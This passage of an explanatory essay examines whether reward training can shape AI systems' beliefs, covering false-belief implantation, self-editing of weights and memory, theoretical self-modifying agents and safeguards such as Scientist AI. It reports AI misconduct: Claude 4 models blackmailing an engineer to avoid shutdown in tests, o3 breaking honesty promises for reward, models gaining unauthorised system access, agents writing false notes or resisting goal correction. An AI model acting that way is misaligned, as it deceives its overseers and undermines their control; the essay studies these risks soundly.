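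Editing did badly on almost every test. Instructions made the model use the claim in its work, but it often abandoned the claim under pressure. Synthetic documents produced beliefs that mostly carried over to related tasks and held up under pressure, and giving the model longer to think, up to about 1,200 tokens (roughly, words), made little difference. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were less firmly believed. For example, the model that had learned a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text containing it.

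Ordinary probes classified most claims from both the instructions and the documents as true. This is a reason to doubt the probes, since the model readily abandoned the claims from the instructions. Slocum and colleagues therefore planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained stricter probes to tell them apart. These probes identified most of the false claims, but missed every one about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about events shortly before.

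A developer can thus give a model a false belief, and how well this works depends on how well the claim fits with everything else the model has learned, not on whether it is true. Bennett's Credamites had a similar limit. But the model is not rewarded for believing, and it acquires the belief by the route that evidence normally takes, much as people do when their government controls the schools and printers.

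Other studies qualify the result. In *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, training the larger of two small Llama models on a single false claim narrowed the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false statements from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on neutral dialogue did not change the gap, but training on mathematics narrowed it to 0.75, so falsehood may not be the only cause. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's answers to direct questions but not its behavior in later tasks.

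*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* found that planted beliefs guided models' actions. A late version of OpenAI's o3 broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time when documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a model to believe whatever claim appeared in a marked place in its instructions. After training on ten thousand claims, the model was tested with simple questions about claims it had never seen. The share of answers that acted on the claim without citing the instructions rose from 9% to 86%. These beliefs still held up less well under challenge than beliefs planted in the usual way. Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model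 for using the claim without mentioning its source. Its scores rose further, but they trusted these scores less because they had rewarded the same behaviour they were using as a sign of belief.

### Whether reward has reached beliefs

So far, reward seems mainly to have changed what models report. In both experiments that rewarded models for convenient falsehoods, their answers changed far more than their ability to distinguish true from false. The measures can detect a change in belief, since they did so when researchers trained models on false documents. The evidence that reward mainly changes reports is strongest for small models and for facts that a model can work out or read in the text it is given. It is much weaker for uncertain matters, such as a business's prospects, where little would correct an inflated estimate. The upward shift in Bottman and Oblomkov's probe scores suggests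 that beliefs may already change a little.

Reward might also affect beliefs through the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that reward training can make this reasoning more self-justifying. A model's beliefs about a case change as it reasons, so it could argue itself into a convenient conclusion during a conversation while its stored knowledge stayed the same.

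## Systems that can edit their own beliefs, and whether they would

Training can change what a system believes without the system choosing anything. A system might also change its own beliefs on purpose, as a person would by believing at will. An ordinary language model can't do this just by deciding to, because its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while people use it. But its internal activity changes from word to word, and models have some control over that activity.

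### Thinking about aquariums

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked several Claude models to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Lindsey then compared each model's internal activity during the writing with previously recorded activity for that word. Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Most still represented it a little when told not to, as people tend to. In Claude Opus 4.1, the newest of them, the representation faded before the last stage of processing, so it had practically no effect on what the model wrote.

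The results were very similar when the prompt promised a reward instead of giving an instruction ("If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded"). The effect was much weaker or absent when the prompt promised the model a reward if *the user* thought about aquariums, so the effect didn't come merely from mentioning aquariums and rewards together.

Here a payoff seems to change an internal state without any action in between, which is close to what Bennett was looking for. But the state isn't a belief, since a model can represent aquariums without taking any claim about them to be true. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) extends the result to a model that also processes images. The model was told to describe a photo of one thing while either imagining a second thing or not thinking about it. Across a range of later layers, it represented the second thing more strongly when told to imagine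 it, for at least 95% of the concepts tested.

Models also seem to respond differently to being told something than to being asked to pretend it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a prompt that apparently changed a model's belief about which model it was. The instruction "Pretend you are Qwen" (a Chinese model) did not have the same effect.

A closer test of belief would ask a model to shift its activity along the internal direction that separates true statements from false ones. The model may be unable to do this. Li (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, showed models sentences labelled by the activity each one produced along some internal direction. The models learned to report and control that activity, but only along a small share of the possible directions.

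### Writing one's own textbook

Some experimental systems write the text that they then learn from, which gives them more influence over their weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write out implications of a passage. They trained a copy of the model on these implications, then asked the copy questions about the passage without showing it the text. If the copy's answers improved, they reinforced the way the model had written the implications.

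The model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly without any training on the passage, and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Adding implications that the model wrote before any practice raised the score to 39.7%, and adding ones it wrote after two rounds of practice raised it to 47.0%. Implications written by the much larger GPT-4.1 raised it to 46.3%.

The model controls its training data, and a fixed procedure turns the data into changes in its weights. This control is indirect, like that of Cook's biology student, who chose his university in order to change his mind. It can still change beliefs, since Slocum and colleagues planted false ones using model-written documents. The reward kept the self-written text accurate because the questions came with correct answers. If Zweiger and colleagues had rewarded the updated model for pleasing customers, the same loop would have favoured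 any text that made the model more pleasing, even if it also made the model wrong about the products.

Most documents don't come with questions and answers, so Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own while the passage is still in its context. That would let the method run on any text, but it would also weaken the check, because a model that misread the passage could write a question with a wrong answer, train itself to give that answer and earn the reward.

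### Notes that a later session reads as fact

Agents that work over many sessions often keep notes, because a model remembers nothing between sessions unless it is stored. *Memory-R1* (2025) describes a system in which one agent manages the notes and another uses them to answer questions. The manager can add, update or delete a note, or do nothing. According to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), its reward depends on how well the other agent then answers. Before training, the manager sometimes mistook new information for a contradiction and deleted a note that was still correct. Training on reward teaches it when to keep both the old note and the new information.

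The manager controls a record, but an agent that treats its notes as fact will act on a false note much as it would on a false belief. It also won't remember why it wrote the note. Bennett had to give his Credamites a special kind of forgetting so they could keep the beliefs they had willed, and these agents already forget in that way. Suppose a company rewards a customer service agent for each case it closes. The agent could note that a customer had confirmed a repair when he hadn't, and in a later session it would read the note and close the case in good faith.

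Training on reward could teach an agent to write false but useful notes. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a note with a small immediate drawback can be worth writing if it helps enough later. In *Memory-R1*, the agent is rewarded for correct answers, so false notes should rarely increase its reward. Whether agents with other rewards learn to write them seems to be an open question.

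### Models that rewrite their weights

In November 2026 a Qwen model with 27 billion weights edited its own weights directly. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave the model a copy of its weights, its marked answers to practice maths problems, and tools for running and changing the copy. They blocked every kind of training, so any new weight value had to come from a program the model wrote. In the main series, the researchers' software tested each edit once on problems the model couldn't see, and the model then decided whether to submit or withdraw it.

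The model withdrew in five of the first eight sessions and submitted an edit in three. The best edit changed one setting by the same amount in many layers and raised the model's accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model finished more of its answers after this edit, and the gain had little to do with mathematical knowledge. In another session, it had observed that 96% of its finished answers were correct but that 80.5% of its answers ran out of space, often because it repeated itself. Smaller models in the same family did badly, and the one with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

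In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) let the edited model write the next edit and repeated this for five generations. Four of the five generations produced an improvement, and accuracy on problems kept out of the process rose from 76.30% to 77.75%. Zhang and Li chose which edits to keep by testing them on a hidden set of problems, without using the model's own opinion of the edits.

These models seem a long way from editing one chosen belief. In *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, Yao (2026) finds that a fixed procedure without a language model could make many of the same repairs, and argues that methods that don't use gradients cannot write in large numbers of facts. *WeightBench* (2026), a test of how well models edit networks, finds that models lack the precision to fix one thing without damaging others. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural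 Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit may succeed through search without the model understanding what it changed.

But single-fact edits don't require much understanding. Researchers have had formulas for them for years, and a model with access to its weights could apply one to itself. Slocum and colleagues found that beliefs changed this way held up badly, though better methods may solve that problem.

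Hieronymi would classify a model's edits to its own weights as managing its mind, and she would be right, because the model acts on its weights as a surgeon acts on a patient. But people are protected from choosing their beliefs partly because the indirect ways of doing so are slow and unreliable, and a program that rewrites a belief in a second would have neither limit.

### Whether an agent would want to

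Suppose an agent could set any of its credences to any value. The animal in the lion example loses 1 if it flees and 10 if it is caught, so at its credence of 0.2 it should flee. If it changes the 0.2 to 0, it will stay. By its current credence, staying loses 2 on average and fleeing loses only 1, so it should not make the change. But an agent that cares only about how things will seem to it afterwards should make the change, because it will then expect to lose nothing.

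The edit might also be permanent. An agent that follows the standard rule for learning from evidence multiplies its old credence by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a credence of zero stays at zero. If the animal learned this way, it would still assign zero probability to lions even as one walked up to it.

The first agent has no reason to avoid *every* edit. It flees whenever its credence is above 0.1, so it would do as well with 0.9 as with 0.2. This changes if it will face varied decisions. Suppose that the cost of fleeing may turn out to be anything between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely, and that the animal learns the cost just before it chooses. With an edited credence *q*, it will flee if the cost is below 10*q*. It will then flee a fraction *q* of the time, at an average cost of 5*q*, and otherwise stay, at an average cost of 2. By its present credence, the total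 is

5*q*² + 2(1 − *q*) = 1.8 + 5(*q* − 0.2)².

This is lowest when *q* is 0.2. So an agent that uses a credence for enough different purposes has a practical reason to leave it unchanged, even if it doesn't value accuracy for its own sake.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proved similar results for agents that can rewrite their goals or their rules for choosing actions. In the paper's model, each action both does something in the world and sets the goals or rules the agent will have at the next step. The agent gives each moment a value from 0 to 1 and discounts later moments by a factor *γ* below 1, so the best possible total is 1 + *γ* + *γ*² + … = 1/(1 − *γ*).

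They compare three agents, including a hedonistic one and a realistic one. The hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the goals it will have then, so it adopts a goal that gives everything the maximum value of 1. In their example, an agent that is supposed to win at chess finds a bug that lets it type a command in place of a move. The hedonistic agent uses the bug to set its own satisfaction permanently to 1. The realistic agent judges the future by its present goals and considers how the change would affect its behavior. It leaves the bug alone because its later self would no longer try to win.

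The third agent, which Everitt and colleagues call ignorant, also uses its present goals, but it predicts the future as if its present self would keep making the decisions. It is indifferent to changing itself, so it might ruin itself by accident. An ignorant animal would assume that it was going to flee the lion anyway. Setting the 0.2 to 0 would therefore seem harmless, and the animal would do it for the slightest gain in comfort.

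Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent cannot modify its beliefs, so none of their theorems is strictly about the lion. They prove that a realistic agent changes how it will choose only if its later choices will be just as good by its original standards. This result seems to extend to beliefs as long as a belief matters only through what the agent does, because changing a belief is then one way of changing how the agent will choose. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had proved something weaker, that an agent which changes itself only for a definite gain will not alter its goals to delude itself.

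A realistic agent has drawbacks. It will resist people who try to correct its goals, and it may switch off its own exploration if exploring lowers its expected score. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the chess program to make it report a win.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study tampering of that last kind. They imagine that everything an agent observes first passes through a box, which the agent can program to alter those observations in any way. They ask which of four idealized agents would use the box.

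An agent that maximizes reward receives the reward as part of what it observes, so it programs the box to show the highest possible reward, which is 1. It may not be sure that the box exists. Call its probability for this *P* and the average reward it could earn honestly *r*. Using the box is worth at least *P*, while not using it is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), so it will use the box at the latest once

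*P* > 1/(2 − *r*).

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, this means a probability of two thirds.

An agent with a goal defined by its observations uses the box to display the shortest sequence that meets that goal. An agent designed to predict its observations correctly uses the box to produce something easy to predict. The fourth agent, designed to rule out as many theories about the world as possible, is the only one that doesn't use the box all the time, because doing so would hide the part of the world it hasn't yet worked out.

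None of these agents edits a belief. The reward-maximizing agent knows that it is using the box, and Ring and Orseau note that it can still reason and receive information about the world. If something outside could rewrite its code, it would have to watch for that threat, and they argue that under simple conditions it would behave exactly like an agent whose only aim was to survive. Such an agent would be dangerous partly because it understood the world so well. The goal-seeking and predicting agents, by contrast, have to give up accurate information about the world to achieve their aims.

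The predicting agent suggests that a desire for accuracy may not protect an agent's beliefs. It wants to be right, and it manages this by arranging to face only easy questions. An agent that wanted its credences to look accurate to it later could similarly edit both a credence and its memory of the evidence. To protect its beliefs, an agent has to want a correct answer to the question it has now, as judged by what it knows now.

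### Why such an agent would still learn

An agent that judges every change by its present credences still has good reason to let evidence change them, as the British statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, summarizes the theorem as showing that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Frank Ramsey had reached the result earlier in an unpublished note, and Torsell identifies a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson as another forerunner.

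The proof is short. Suppose that an observation could have several results *e*, with probabilities P(*e*), and let U(*a*, *e*) be the expected value of an act *a* if the result is *e*. An agent that doesn't look has to choose one act for all the results. An agent that looks can choose the best act for each. So

max over *a* of Σ P(*e*) U(*a*, *e*) ≤ Σ P(*e*) [max over *a* of U(*a*, *e*)].

The right-hand side can't be smaller, because the agent that looks can always do whatever it would have done without looking. It is larger if some result would lead the agent to a better act.

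Suppose the animal can sniff the air before deciding. It will smell lion 90% of the time if there is one and 10% if there isn't, so it has a 26% chance of smelling lion. If it does, its credence rises to about 0.69 and it flees. If it doesn't, its credence falls to about 0.03 and it stays. It loses an average of 0.26 from fleeing and 0.2 from lions it fails to smell. The total is 0.46, compared with 1 for fleeing without sniffing.

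Sniffing and editing can both bring the animal's credence close to 0, but the animal can tell in advance how they differ. Before it sniffs, it expects its later credence to be 0.26 × 0.69 + 0.74 × 0.03, which is still about 0.2. Sniffing will lower the credence mostly when there is no lion, whereas an edit would lower it whether or not there was one.

Good's theorem also bears on the indirect ways people get around their inability to believe at will. Clifford's shipowner refused to look at evidence he could have had with little more effort than thinking about it. An agent that satisfied Good's assumptions would have looked, but those assumptions are demanding. The agent has to maximize expected value and revise its credences by the standard rule. The observation has to be free, and it must not itself affect whether the agent's acts succeed. In Alexander's example, looking isn't free because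 expecting a lion is unpleasant. A woman who knows that she will believe a partisan newspaper without allowing for its slant doesn't revise her credences by the standard rule, and she may be right not to open it.

### When a false belief would pay

Some payoffs don't come from the agent's own decisions, and these can make an edit worthwhile even by its current credences. The billionaire who offers Dr. Fisch $1,000,000 to expect the herring late is paying for the belief itself. If Dr. Fisch could edit his beliefs and stood to lose only $50,000 by fishing at the wrong time, a realistic assessment would favor accepting. He would know when he accepted that the new belief was false, so he wouldn't be deceiving himself about the bargain.

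Offers to reward a belief require someone who can tell whether it is held. Among people, such offers are mostly thought experiments, although a seller may well sell more of a product she sincerely admires. They could be more common for AI systems, because developers can use probes to examine a model's internal activity, however imperfectly. A model that expected developers to retrain it for holding a certain belief would have a practical reason to give up that belief. A patient also has a practical reason to believe he will recover if he can recover only by believing it, and in his case the belief would turn out true.

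Dr. Fisch would want to restore his old belief once he had the money, but he couldn't rely on himself to do it. After the edit he would think the herring really were coming late, so restoring the old belief would look to him like adopting a mistake. He would have to arrange the reversal beforehand, in a form his later self couldn't cancel.

A belief can also be costly to bear. Suppose that the animal facing varied decisions suffers a distress of *c* × *q* from expecting lions. Its total cost is then 1.8 + 5(*q* − 0.2)² + *cq*, which is lowest at

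*q* = 0.2 − *c*/10

as long as *c* is no more than 2. With *c* = 0.5 it would edit its credence to 0.15, and with *c* = 2 it would edit it to 0. Any distress at all makes some edit worthwhile, because a small error costs the animal almost nothing. (If it could edit everything about itself, it would do better to remove the distress and keep the 0.2.)

The human inability to believe at will doesn't weaken as the reward grows. Feldman doesn't become slightly more confident of snow for fifty dollars and much more confident for a million. But an agent that keeps its beliefs accurate only because accurate beliefs are useful will distort them whenever the reward exceeds the value of the accuracy it loses, and a small reward is enough for a small distortion. An interest in accuracy could protect beliefs as well as the inability does only if it outweighed the other rewards the agent was likely to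 meet, or if nothing rewarded the agent for its beliefs apart from the decisions they led to. The agent would also need to judge edits by its present credences, foresee how they would change its behaviour, and care about the world and not just about what it will observe.

Even then, the interest would protect the agent's beliefs only from the agent's own edits, and reward training could weaken that interest just as it can change a belief.

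## Engineered substitutes for the human inability

If designers want more protection than an agent's own interest in accuracy provides, they have to find other ways to stop payoffs from influencing its beliefs. They can keep reward from affecting the part of the system that predicts, or build a system that only predicts. They can also restrict what a system writes to its own weights and notes, or try to train it to care about the truth.

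### Separate learning signals

Abram Demski gives a reason to expect some separation in any system that learns to act. In *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019), he asks how a learner turns feedback into improvement. A learner that predicts rain and then sees sunshine knows which prediction was wrong and in which direction to correct it, so Demski says prediction gets its gradients "for free". Learning to act is harder. If a company earns $100,000 in a quarter, the figure doesn't show whether its chief executive deserves a bonus, because nobody knows which of her decisions mattered or what would have happened if she had decided differently.

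One common solution is actor-critic learning, which divides the system into a critic that predicts how much reward is still to come and an actor that chooses what to do. If the critic's prediction rises from 4 points to 6 after the actor makes a move, the training program strengthens the tendency to make that move. The program adjusts the critic only to correct its errors, so it doesn't reinforce predictions for being high. If the critic predicts 6 points and the system collects 3, the program lowers its estimate for that situation.

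Demski concludes that learners seem to need an "incorruptible" layer that learns how things are, which they then use to train the layer that acts. To illustrate the danger of lacking such a layer, he describes a kind of program that John Holland began developing in the 1970s, in which small rules passed credit to one another for helping to produce good results. Some rules accumulated credit by triggering useful rules without contributing anything themselves, and this was hard to prevent. Demski fears that beliefs could become similar parasites if rewards could influence them.

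Demski calls this part of his argument conjectural, and the claim that learners *need* two layers is probably too strong. A training program can simply strengthen whatever the system did before a good result. It will often reward the wrong actions, but over many attempts the errors tend to cancel out. When a reader raised this objection, he agreed that one version of the method was a plausible counterexample. Developers often train language models on reward in roughly this way. A capable learner can therefore do without a protected layer, and engineers who want one have to build it in.

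DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is a working system with such a layer. It was the first program to learn from scratch, without human examples, to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft. Its world model compresses the picture on the screen into a set of numbers and learns to reconstruct the picture from them, predict how they will change, and predict the reward. The acting part then trains on sequences of events that the world model generates, and this training does not change the world model. If the world model predicts that the next step leads into lava, the acting part can improve its score by learning not to take that step, but not by changing the prediction.

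Reward still somewhat influences DreamerV3's world model, because the model is trained partly to predict it. But training favors accurate predictions equally whether the reward is low or high, so this influence doesn't bias the model's predictions toward high rewards.

The separation leaves open the path that the lion detector illustrated, because the acting part decides where to look and so what the world model learns from. Choosing between plans can also make an agent too optimistic, even when no reward has changed the model. Suppose ten plans are each worth 5, and the model's estimate of each is independently 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. An agent that picks the plan with the highest estimate will expect 6 and get 5, unless all ten estimates are too low, which has a probability of about one in a thousand. Experience will correct the estimate, but only after the agent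 has acted on it.

Engineers can go further and freeze the world model by fixing its parameters before any training on reward begins. Reward then can't change the model, even indirectly by influencing what the system observes. But a frozen model also can't learn anything new or correct its mistakes. The part of the system that learns from reward can still develop its own estimates and use them instead of the frozen model's.

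### Deciding what is worth predicting

Demski himself has two objections to a protected layer. The first is that goals have to influence the predicting part somehow. No learner can predict everything, so something has to determine that lions deserve more attention than blades of grass, and how much computation to spend on them. Under a strict separation, the part with the goals can't influence these decisions.

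Value-aware model learning, which Amir-massoud Farahmand and colleagues proposed in 2017, gives up strict separation for this reason. It trains a model to be accurate only where inaccuracy would affect the system's estimate of how well things will go. If P(*s*) is the true probability of an outcome *s*, Q(*s*) the model's probability and V(*s*) the value of the outcome, then in its simplest form the loss is

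(Σ [P(*s*) − Q(*s*)] × V(*s*))².

Suppose a path has a 10% chance of a lion and a 10% chance of a snake, and meeting either carries a penalty of 10 for an animal. A model that gives lions 20% and snakes 0% is badly wrong about both. But its probabilities and the true ones both give an expected penalty of 2, so the loss is zero and training doesn't correct the error. If the animal later becomes immune to snake venom, the path's true expected penalty falls to 1, while the model's estimate stays at 2. The animal will then take a detour with a penalty of 1.5 when it should have used the path.

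The approach can work extremely well for a fixed goal. MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered go, chess and shogi, uses a related method. Its model learns to predict rewards, the likely result and promising moves, but not to reproduce the board.

Training of this kind isn't wishful, because the loss penalises overestimates of value as much as underestimates. But the training does make the model inaccurate about whatever doesn't currently matter, which becomes a problem when the goal or the situation changes.

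A designer can also let goals determine how much each question counts in training without biasing the answers, as long as the weight doesn't depend on how the question turns out. If training counts every yellowish shape in the grass five times as heavily, the detector's best estimate is still 0.2, because multiplying the loss on those shapes by five doesn't change which estimate minimizes it. But if training doubles the weight of only the shapes that turn out to be lions, the best estimate rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or about 0.33.

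Demski's second objection is that a system with a protected layer amounts to two agents, one that wants to succeed and one that wants to be accurate. If the first could redesign the whole system, it might want to get rid of the second, though Demski adds that doing so would remove the structure that made it an agent. A reader replied that he wants his beliefs to be accurate and thinks of them as a pocket calculator, a tool that is useful to him without sharing his goals. This is a good answer if beliefs matter only for the decisions they lead to, but it doesn't cover Dr. Fisch, whom somebody would pay for the belief itself. A designer who expects such offers also has to prevent the acting part from changing the predicting part.

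In the discussion that followed, Demski suggested a remedy: give the predicting part information about what the acting part is doing. His example is a logical inductor, an idealised reasoner that assigns probabilities to claims and improves them over time. An agent that used one couldn't reliably fool it, because the inductor's predictions would take the agent's plans into account. Similarly, a lion detector with information that the animal was avoiding the bushes wouldn't use the 2% it had learned on open ground as evidence about the bushes, much as the woman discounts her newspapers because she remembers why she chose them.

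This remedy makes the choice of evidence much less dangerous, but it can't supply missing evidence. The detector would only register that it lacked data on how common lions were in the bushes. Demski also assumes that nobody tampers with the predictor's hardware or with what it observes, so the remedy doesn't protect against a delusion box.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Designers can avoid conflict between the two parts by leaving out the one that acts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed such a system, called Scientist AI. The paper's lead author, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also leads the research at LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing Scientist AI.

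In the 2025 version, a world model generates theories that might explain the data and gives each of them a probability by Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory).

The prior favours simple theories, and the likelihood favours theories that make the data probable. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories. The calculation doesn't include how pleasant or useful a theory would be.

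Nobody can carry out this calculation exactly, so neural networks must approximate it. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power brings the networks closer to the single correct answer, whereas more training on reward gives a system more chances to learn how to cheat. But the search might never find the best theory. They compare the search to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, and suggest at least giving the system every theory that human scientists have proposed.

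*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) specifies a training method that starts by sorting the data. Measurements, proofs and the results of running code count as facts. Almost everything else enters the data only as a record that somebody made a certain claim, with its source and date. The system, called the Predictor, has to infer whether the claim is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a forecast that global temperatures will rise by a certain amount. The Predictor learns as a fact that someone made the forecast, but has to infer whether temperatures will rise by that amount.

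This matters for comfortable beliefs, such as an owner's belief that their business plan will succeed. Suppose that 20% of plans succeed, and that owners predict success for 95% of the plans that succeed and 90% of those that fail. A model that learns to imitate owners will nearly always predict success. If a model instead treats the owner's prediction as evidence, it multiplies the prior odds of 0.25 by 0.95/0.90, which raises the probability of success from 20% to about 21%.

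The second requirement is that training be consequence-invariant, meaning that nothing in it depends on what happens after the Predictor gives an answer. This requires more than a stop-gradient. Bengio and colleagues also rule out using deployment results to choose between versions of the Predictor, which would be an outer loop like the one that taught Krueger's learners to make their own questions easier. A company that kept whichever version its customers liked best would break the rule, even if it had trained every version only on prediction.

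The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, and the design uses this ability as a safeguard. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%. Before releasing this figure, the surrounding software asks how likely serious harm would be if it did so and how likely it would be if it didn't. Suppose that the answers are 30% and 1%. The software compares their log-odds:

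ln(0.30/0.70) − ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ −0.85 + 4.60 = 3.75.

If this difference is above a limit that the designers have chosen, the user gets no prediction. Bengio has said in a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, that such a system may withhold what it knows but won't lie. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to report what it really believes.)

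Training might produce a dangerous Predictor by chance, even without rewarding harmful behavior. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely, because causing serious harm would require coordinated errors that training never encourages. Suppose a disaster would happen only if the Predictor underestimated the danger in twenty separate answers, and it was equally likely to err in either direction each time. If the errors were independent, the probability of underestimating the danger in all twenty would be 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

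However, errors in a neural network are seldom independent. One faulty internal estimate, such as a tendency to underestimate the danger of familiar chemicals, could affect all twenty answers. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that such shared errors are rare among the predictors that training might produce. Bengio and colleagues state this assumption and give reasons for it, but only experiments can show whether it holds for real networks. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them.

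If the training works as intended, it prevents reward from influencing belief more completely than DreamerV3 does, because the Predictor doesn't choose its own data either. But whoever assembles the data can still mislead it. Bengio and colleagues require that nobody select the observations in order to deceive the system, a condition Clifford's shipowner would not have met. They also haven't written the program meant to sort facts from claims, and their argument doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

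The obvious drawback is that the Predictor only answers questions. Other software has to take any actions, with the Predictor checking them for danger. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, reports that Bengio now believes the same predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics mentioned in the same interview doubt that the design would be technically sound in practice, and worry that it will arrive too late to matter because the leading systems are improving so quickly. If an agent built around the Predictor learned from reward, the agent could develop convenient beliefs, like any other reward-trained system.

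### Write limits and records of origin

Keeping reward out of training doesn't stop a system from editing itself afterwards. The simplest protection is to deny it write access. A company can run a model without letting it change its own weights, and can let an agent add notes to its memory but not alter or delete old ones. The agent in *Memory-R1*, by contrast, could both alter and delete old notes.

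A less drastic measure is to let a system propose changes that something else has to approve. Zhang and Li let a model edit its own weights but kept only the edits that did well on hidden problems. Such a test blocks edits that make the model worse at mathematics, but not edits that make it more optimistic about the products of the company using it, unless some of the hidden problems are about those products.

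Forbidding all self-editing would rule out useful kinds. The model that Zweiger and colleagues studied, for instance, learned much more from a passage when it could also train on its own writing about the passage. An agent that can't revise its notes will accumulate outdated ones.

Recording the origin, or provenance, of each stored claim makes it harder for a system to mislead itself while still allowing it to write. Each claim carries a note of who made it, when, and on what evidence. The Scientist AI design requires this for training data, and an agent's memory could use the same scheme. The customer service agent, for example, wrote down that a customer had confirmed a repair when he hadn't. If the note had to link to the customer's message, a later session would find no message and could ask him again. Such a record also prevents the kind of forgetting that Bennett's Credamites relied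 on.

It also prevents an agent from becoming more confident by repeating itself. Suppose the agent starts out undecided about whether a repair worked, and one honest report triples the odds that it did. One report should raise its confidence to 75%. If it finds five notes and treats them as independent reports, the odds rise to 3⁵ = 243 to 1, and it becomes more than 99% confident. If the notes show that all five came from the same phone call, it should stay at 75%.

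Knowing where a belief came from helps a system only if it acts on that knowledge. Cook's biology student remembered exactly how he had come to believe in evolution, but it didn't bother him because his standards had changed too. Training that rewards an agent for closing cases could similarly teach it to accept its own notes without checking the evidence attached to them. A designer would need separate software to check that evidence.

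Limits on write access also depend on the security around them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without their usual safeguards on hacking, and in three of the incidents they reached the internet because someone had misconfigured the test environment. None of the incidents involved a model changing its own weights, but a system that can break into other computers might also be able to break into the one that stores its memory.

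### Rewarding and teaching truthfulness

The remaining approach is to keep training on reward but use some of the reward to favour accuracy. Suppose that a model gives an answer and also states its confidence *q* that the answer is right. It earns 1 for a correct answer and loses (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right or *q*² if it is wrong. If its internal estimate that the answer is right is *p*, it can expect to earn

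*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*².

The slope of the expected reward with respect to *q* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the reward is highest when the model states a confidence equal to *p*. The expected reward is then *p*². In the treaty example, where the model assigns a 70% probability to 1648, answering 1648 with 70% confidence gives an expected reward of 0.49, while answering 1649 with 30% confidence gives 0.09. The model should still give its best answer, but overstating its confidence no longer raises the expected reward.

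This removes the incentive to overstate confidence only if nothing else rewards optimism. Suppose a model is asked how likely a business plan is to succeed. It loses (1 − *q*)² or *q*² as before, but the owner also gives it a bonus of *b* × *q* for sounding hopeful. The best answer is now *q* = *p* + *b*/2. With *b* = 0.4, a model that thinks the plan has a 20% chance will say 40%. The method also requires the trainer to find out whether the plan succeeded, and for many questions on which people want flattery, nobody knows the answer until long after training ends.

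Developers also try to teach models general principles, hoping these will guide them where no reward can check the answer. Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution*, a description of the values and behaviour it wants its Claude models to have, for this purpose in training. The document acknowledges that the models may not always live up to it. How far such training carries over to new situations is disputed.

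*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the more hopeful evidence. It addresses a problem seen in Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, misconduct fell to about 3%.

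They then tried conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. These were much less like the test but worked about as well, with a small fraction of the text. Almost all of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution better. Without the rewriting, the rate of misconduct was 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

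Lindsey (2026) is less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He works on interpretability at Anthropic, where Kutasov and colleagues did these experiments, and wrote this seven months later.

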